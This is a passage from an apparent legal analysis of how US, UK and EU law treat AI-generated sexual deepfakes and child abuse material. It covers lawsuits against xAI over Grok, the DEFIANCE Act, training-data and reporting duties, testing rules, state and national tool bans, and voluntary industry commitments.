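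In September, a judge refused to move the adults' case to Texas or pause it for related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Other judges in the same district had enforced X's Texas clause. The ruling is the plaintiffs' most useful win so far, because a Texas judge would probably have been less sympathetic to them and a pause could have lasted years. A New York case went the other way on location, and Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that ruling. Separately, xAI has sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification tools. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on July 31 and again on September 4, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

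### The DEFIANCE Act

Masha's Law helps a girl only if the picture of her is child pornography or involves another listed crime. A fake that shows only nudity often doesn't qualify, and a 2022 federal law that allows suits over intimate images was written for real ones. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that law to fakes. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced and passed by both chambers.

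Under the bill summarized in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the person shown in a fake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known there was no consent or recklessly ignored that possibility, and labeling the picture as fake would be no defense. Fixed damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She could sue under a pseudonym and would have ten years to do so from the day she discovers the picture or turns 18, whichever is later.

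The long deadline for suing suits school cases, since a girl could wait until she is an adult and the boy has an income. A boy of 14 could therefore face a claim for $150,000 well into his twenties, whatever a juvenile court had already decided. The bill would probably do less against the companies. A company would be liable only if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the person pictured had not consented, which is harder to show when its software made the picture automatically. The makers of an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photos would have trouble denying knowledge or recklessness, but a victim would first have to find them. xAI could still raise Section 230 as a defense, which the bill does not appear to change.

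## Legal duties of model developers

A victim can sue a developer only after its software has produced a picture of her, but criminal law and regulation apply from the day the developer starts collecting training data. No single US statute sets out these duties. Most come from laws that Congress wrote for people who collect abuse images or companies that store other people's files, and some fit AI developers better than others.

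### Training data

Developers train image models on very large collections of pictures, usually copied from the public web, and some of those pictures are CSAM. Knowingly possessing child pornography is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 2252A, which has no exception for research or machine learning. A developer that has no idea a few files among billions are illegal does not meet the "knowingly" requirement, but it loses that protection for a given file once it learns what the file is.

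A developer that avoids checking its data may still be treated as knowing what the data contains. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court explained that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that suspects a problem in its data and cancels a planned scan is therefore taking a legal risk. A company that never considered the problem is probably safe from prosecution, but since late 2023 few could plausibly claim to be in that position.

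In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published an analysis of LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by a German nonprofit. The dataset consists of nearly six billion captions with links to pictures on the web. It contains no images, but anyone who trains a model on it downloads the pictures. Thiel flagged 3,226 entries as suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. He had no legal right to collect or view such pictures, so he relied on hashes and other automated checks, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified matches.

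LAION withdrew the dataset within days. It then compared the entries with lists from child protection groups, removed 2,236 links, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Removing the links did not affect pictures that developers had already downloaded or models they had already trained. Thiel recommended that companies stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards, but no law required them to.

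It is unclear whether a trained model could itself count as child sexual abuse material. Federal law counts stored data as a "visual depiction" if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image", and image models sometimes memorize a few training pictures closely enough to reproduce them. A prosecutor could argue that a model that had memorized an abuse picture contains it. Both this and the company's knowledge of it would be difficult to prove, and no US court appears to have accepted the argument.

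Amazon's scans of its data produced most of the AI-related CyberTipline reports in 2025. The company told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it deliberately sets a low threshold for flagging files, which produces many false positives, so the reports don't show how much CSAM was in the data. Amazon has a legal reason to be cautious, since knowingly keeping an unlawful picture is a crime, while wrongly reporting a lawful one has little consequence for the company.

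No federal statute requires a developer to scan its training data for abuse material, and a company that scans and finds some takes on legal duties as a result. Judge Lee suggested in *Anderegg* that AI tools might increase demand for real abuse material as training data, but that concern was about people who seek it out. More commonly, companies collect it by accident and have little legal reason to check for it. In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act to strengthen the incentive to check. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would write voluntary practices for screening datasets, and developers that followed them would get limited protection from liability.

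### Testing a model before release

A model may still be able to produce CSAM after developers remove it from the training data. The most direct test is to prompt the model for such material, but in the United States the tester may commit a crime if the model generates it.

Someone who tests whether a model can generate sexual images of minors could, depending on the output, be knowingly possessing child pornography or producing an obscene image in violation of section 1466A. The *Anderegg* ruling would not protect the tester, because it covers only possession at home. Making synthetic images that are not obscene and do not resemble any real child is lawful, but the tester cannot know beforehand which kind the model will produce.

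Motive is no defense to any of these crimes. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a company's safety team, but the team's lawyers can't rely on every federal and state prosecutor to decline. Congress has protected online providers from most liability for holding files as part of a report to NCMEC, but that protection does not cover making new ones.

Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, argued in the *New York Times* in January 2026 that Congress should give legal protection to companies that test their models in good faith. Such protection would let developers check directly, before release, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of minors, which they cannot do now. It would also remove the excuse that existing law gives careless developers for not testing. But a general exemption for "research" would give offenders a defense. The test images could also leak, and some could depict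 real children. Congress could reduce these risks by approving testers in advance and requiring them to destroy the images they produce.

#### Britain's authorized testers

*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that creating or possessing such material is illegal in the UK in all contexts, so most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" to test their models. In November 2025 ministers proposed changing the Crime and Policing Bill so that they could authorize a small number of organizations to test directly. The candidates include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

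An earlier version of the bill contained a testing power limited to CSAM. Hanson, the Home Office minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the new version also covers advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Companies could then use one legal route to test for several kinds of illegal output.

The power protects testers only after ministers write regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and authorize particular testers under conditions. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's assurance that these will include "strict mandatory operational safeguards", and the regulations may make it a crime to break them. AISI says the conditions should stop images from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who have to see them.

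The bill became law in the spring of 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made the regulations by early December. Until they do, a British developer that generated a test image would commit the same offense as before. Unlike the United States, Britain has a legal mechanism for such testing, but developers can't use it yet.

### Reporting to NCMEC

A developer that runs a model as a service has one main federal duty, which is to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC under 18 U.S.C. 2258A. The duty applies to a "provider", meaning a service that lets people send and receive electronic communications or one that stores or processes data for the public over a network. Congress wrote that definition for email and file storage, but a hosted chatbot fits it well because the company processes users' pictures and requests on its own computers.

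A developer that only publishes a model for others to download processes nothing for them, so it is not a provider with a duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It also never learns what people make with the model on their own computers. A company that runs a public service probably has to report CSAM it finds in its own training data as well, because the duty depends on what a provider knows and has no exception for files the provider collected itself. A university that builds a dataset and offers no public service has no duty to report CSAM it finds, but it cannot knowingly keep the files.

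Providers must report apparent violations of the main child pornography laws. The REPORT Act, enacted in May 2024, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. It also raised the fines, which for a second failure to report now reach $1 million for the largest providers and $850,000 for others. Federal law does not require companies to report violations of Section 1466A, such as obscene cartoons. They must report realistic synthetic images, however, because these appear to violate the ban on images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and a moderator can't tell whether the child exists.

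Requests that a model refuses are harder to classify. Attempting to produce or obtain child pornography is a crime, so a typed request could be an apparent violation even if the model produced no image. A company could also read the request as fantasy or a joke. Providers may choose to report crimes that seem to be planned or imminent, and a cautious company will probably report clear requests either as apparent violations or as planned or imminent crimes.

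#### Why a report may be useless

Congress made the report compulsory but left its contents "at the sole discretion of the provider". The statute lists what a company may include, such as the user's identity, location and messages, and the image itself. A company can meet the requirement while sending almost none of this, which helps explain why so many AI-related reports contain too little detail.

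Some reports contain little information because the company has no more to give. An image copied from the web for training comes with a web address at best and no user to identify, which helps explain the reports from Amazon. A chatbot company usually has the user's account, IP address and conversation. But even if xAI's tip about Jane Doe 4's stepfather contained as little as she alleges, the company may still have met its federal reporting duty. The Ninth Circuit has let victims sue Twitter for being slow to report, but the statute would give much less support to a claim that a timely report contained too little information.

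The STOP CSAM Act, a Senate bill, would require providers to include some details that are now optional in their reports of child sexual abuse material. This would help police most with images made on hosted AI services, where those details exist. It would not help with images made on a home computer.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Until recently, lawmakers punished the people who made or shared sexual images of minors. Several legislatures have now banned software that generates these images. The laws differ most in whether they cover general-purpose models that people can misuse or only tools built to make them.

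| Law | What it bans | Does it cover a general-purpose model? | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, H.F. 1606 | Letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, or advertising a tool that does so | Yes | $500,000 for each access, download or use, and victims can sue | In force August 1; paused by a federal appeals court on October 2 |
| California, AB 621 | Running a service whose primary purpose is sexual deepfakes, or knowingly or recklessly helping to make and share them | Only if its owner knowingly or recklessly helps | $50,000 per violation in a public prosecutor's suit; victims can claim up to $250,000 in fixed damages | In force January 1; no known challenge |
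| UK, section 72 | Making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating CSAM | The government says no | Five years in prison | Passed, but not yet in force |
| UK, section 99 | Making or supplying a tool for faking intimate images of adults | Only if a reasonable person would see it as made or supplied for that use | Three years in prison | In force June 29 |
| EU, AI Act amendment | Systems intended to generate CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images, and systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher | Applies from December 2 |

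#### Minnesota

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture, meaning alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not. The ban applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body belongs to the person shown. A victim can recover up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

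The law applies regardless of a tool's main purpose, so it covers Grok as well as nudify apps. It has no defense for a company that took reasonable precautions. If one user in Minnesota gets past good safeguards, the company may have "allowed" the result, although it could argue that it did not allow something it was actively trying to prevent. The main exemption is for software that requires a user's own technical skill, defined as a substantial use of individual skill and judgment, which protects ordinary photo-editing programs.

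xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to suspend it, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. "If xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm," he wrote in the September ruling that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes, it would have acted sooner. He did not decide the free speech claim, and acknowledged that the constitutional issues "are complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). By then xAI had already changed how Grok worked in the state, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

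xAI then won in the Eighth Circuit, which on October 2 put the law on hold while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. It does not reveal whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional or only that xAI should not have to risk the penalties in the meantime.

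Minnesota's best argument is procedural. xAI wants the whole law struck down before anyone has enforced it, so under *Moody v. NetChoice* it can win only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A ban on software that undresses children is unlikely to fail that test. The state's Attorney General argues in a court filing that xAI effectively concedes that the law has many valid applications.

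xAI can attack two features of the law. First, it makes no exception for consent, so an adult can't use such a tool on her own photograph. Second, it borrows its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which includes the buttocks and inner thigh, so a realistic edit that changes someone's jeans into a swimsuit could count as nudifying. These features matter more in the Eighth Circuit than elsewhere because *Anderson* requires strict scrutiny there even for altered images of real children. Legislators could fix both problems without weakening the protection of minors by adding a consent exception for adults and narrowing the list of body parts.

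The law also leaves Section 230 unchanged. If a court holds that Grok's pictures are its users' content, xAI would have a Section 230 defense in addition to a First Amendment one.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) targets any "deepfake pornography service", meaning one whose primary purpose is to create sexual images by digital means. The law presumes that the operator knows the person shown did not consent, and a notice telling users to get consent is no defense. If the person was a minor when the picture was made, consent doesn't matter. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*.

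The law's most useful provision covers companies that help keep a sexual deepfake service running, which could include web hosts and payment processors. A victim or public prosecutor can send such a company evidence of what the service does. If the company has not stopped supplying the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. When a foreign app such as ClothOff relies on American suppliers, a victim who cannot reach the app's operator may be able to sue those suppliers. The law exempts internet access providers and any conduct protected by Section 230, a protection that some suppliers will probably claim.

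A general-purpose chatbot is not a deepfake pornography service, because it has a different primary purpose. Its owner could still be liable for recklessly aiding someone who makes and shares a fake, but a plaintiff would have to prove the recklessness without the presumptions that make cases against nudify apps easier.

#### Britain

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalizes making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating CSAM. The term covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes a model file. A company can commit the offense, and so can a director who consented. A host that unknowingly stores such a file for a user is not liable if it removes the file promptly after learning of it.

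The government wrote the offense for people who adapt existing models to create CSAM and sometimes sell the results. The UK Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also says the offense "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute mostly supports this, since a general model is not "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM just because it can create it. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and the statute does not specify how much misuse a developer can know about before its product looks adapted for the purpose. Anyone charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

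Section 99 of the Act makes it a crime to supply tools for faking intimate images. It came into force on June 29, 2026, together with a 48-hour limit for platforms to remove intimate images. Anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use has a defense. The offense borrows a definition that covers only images of adults. Section 72 covers children, but the official text marks it as prospective, and ministers still have to choose its starting date. Until it takes effect, supplying a tool that fakes nudes only of children is not a specific crime in England, although making such images has long been illegal there.

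#### The European Union

The EU added its ban on nudification apps to the AI Act, its general law on AI, through an amending regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates that regulation to July 24, 2026. The ban began to apply on December 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so nobody has yet had time to enforce it.

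*Next stop on the digital omnibus*, from the law firm Paul Weiss, describes two EU bans. The first covers systems intended to generate CSAM or nonconsensual intimate material. The second covers systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The second ban reaches much further than the "outright ban on AI nudification apps" that a member of the European Parliament who negotiated the law described in the Parliament's *AI Act*. It could make a mainstream image generator with weak filters illegal in the EU even if its maker never wanted anyone to use it to create such material.

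This rule suits general-purpose tools better than Minnesota's. "Reproducible" should exclude a single freak result, and a company with good safeguards is not liable for every user who defeats them. The drawback is that nobody yet knows which safeguards regulators will accept as adequate. Developers would naturally test whether the output is reproducible, but generating the images to do so may break national criminal law.

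### Voluntary commitments

Companies had promised some of these safeguards before legislatures required them. In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another American nonprofit, published a set of principles, "Safety by Design". The first companies to sign included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, but xAI was not among them. The signatories agreed to remove CSAM from their training data and report it, test models for such misuse, release models only after checking them, and keep improving their safeguards afterward. In September 2024 several developers also promised the White House to source their data responsibly and guard against sexual images of real people.

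AISI has since published a safety protocol with Thorn for developers and the sites that host models. It covers monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse. AISI says some problems remain unsolved, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model output. It also warns that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own machines.

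No agency can fine a company just for breaking a voluntary commitment of this kind, and US law prevents signatories from fully keeping some of the promises, such as testing for CSAM. The promises still have legal effects. A company that advertises its commitments and ignores them may be deceiving consumers, which is close to the theory in Oregon's suit over Grok. A plaintiff claiming negligence can also cite the principles as evidence of what a careful developer does. Companies therefore have a reason not to sign, since they can't break a promise they never made, but a company that doesn't sign may still have to explain to a jury why it didn't take precautions its competitors thought worthwhile.

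### Three developers

Suppose three companies have customers in the United States, Britain and the EU. The first runs an image-editing chatbot on its own servers. The second trains an image model and publishes it for anyone to download. The third has built a nudify app on that model.

| Duty | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight image model | Nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowingly keeping CSAM in training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may have collected no data |
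| Not generating CSAM as a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting to NCMEC | Yes | Only for services it runs itself | Probably, because it processes users' pictures |
| Minnesota's ban (paused) | Yes | Unclear; the ban covers downloads, but running the model may take technical skill | Yes |
| California's AB 621 | Only for knowing or reckless help | Only for knowing or reckless help | Yes |
| UK ban on CSAM tools (not in force) | No, on the government's reading | No, on the government's reading, but a user who adapts the model for CSAM is covered | Only if made or adapted for pictures of children |
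| UK ban on tools for faking adults | Probably not, if it blocks such requests | Probably not, but it has fewer steps available to prevent misuse | Yes |
| EU ban | Yes, unless its safeguards are adequate | Probably only once someone builds it into a product | Yes |
| Safety by Design | If it signs | If it signs | If it signs, which is unlikely |

In the EU, an open-weight developer's legal position depends on whether it has released a model or a system. The AI Act bans certain AI systems, and a model normally becomes a system only when someone adds at least an interface. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems, so a developer that publishes its model with a ready-made image-generation app cannot use the exemption to avoid the ban.

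Suppose a 15-year-old boy wants a fake nude of a classmate. If he asks the chatbot, the company can refuse. If its system produces a picture that looks like child pornography, the company must report it once it learns of it, and it probably knows whose account he used. If he uses the nudify app, the operator has nearly every duty in the table but may ignore them all from abroad. In that case, California's rule for suppliers is probably the most practical way to reach the operator. If he runs the open-weight model on his own computer, no company sees the request or the result. The developer's duties mostly ended when it published the model, and any safeguard it left out is very hard to add to the copies people already have.
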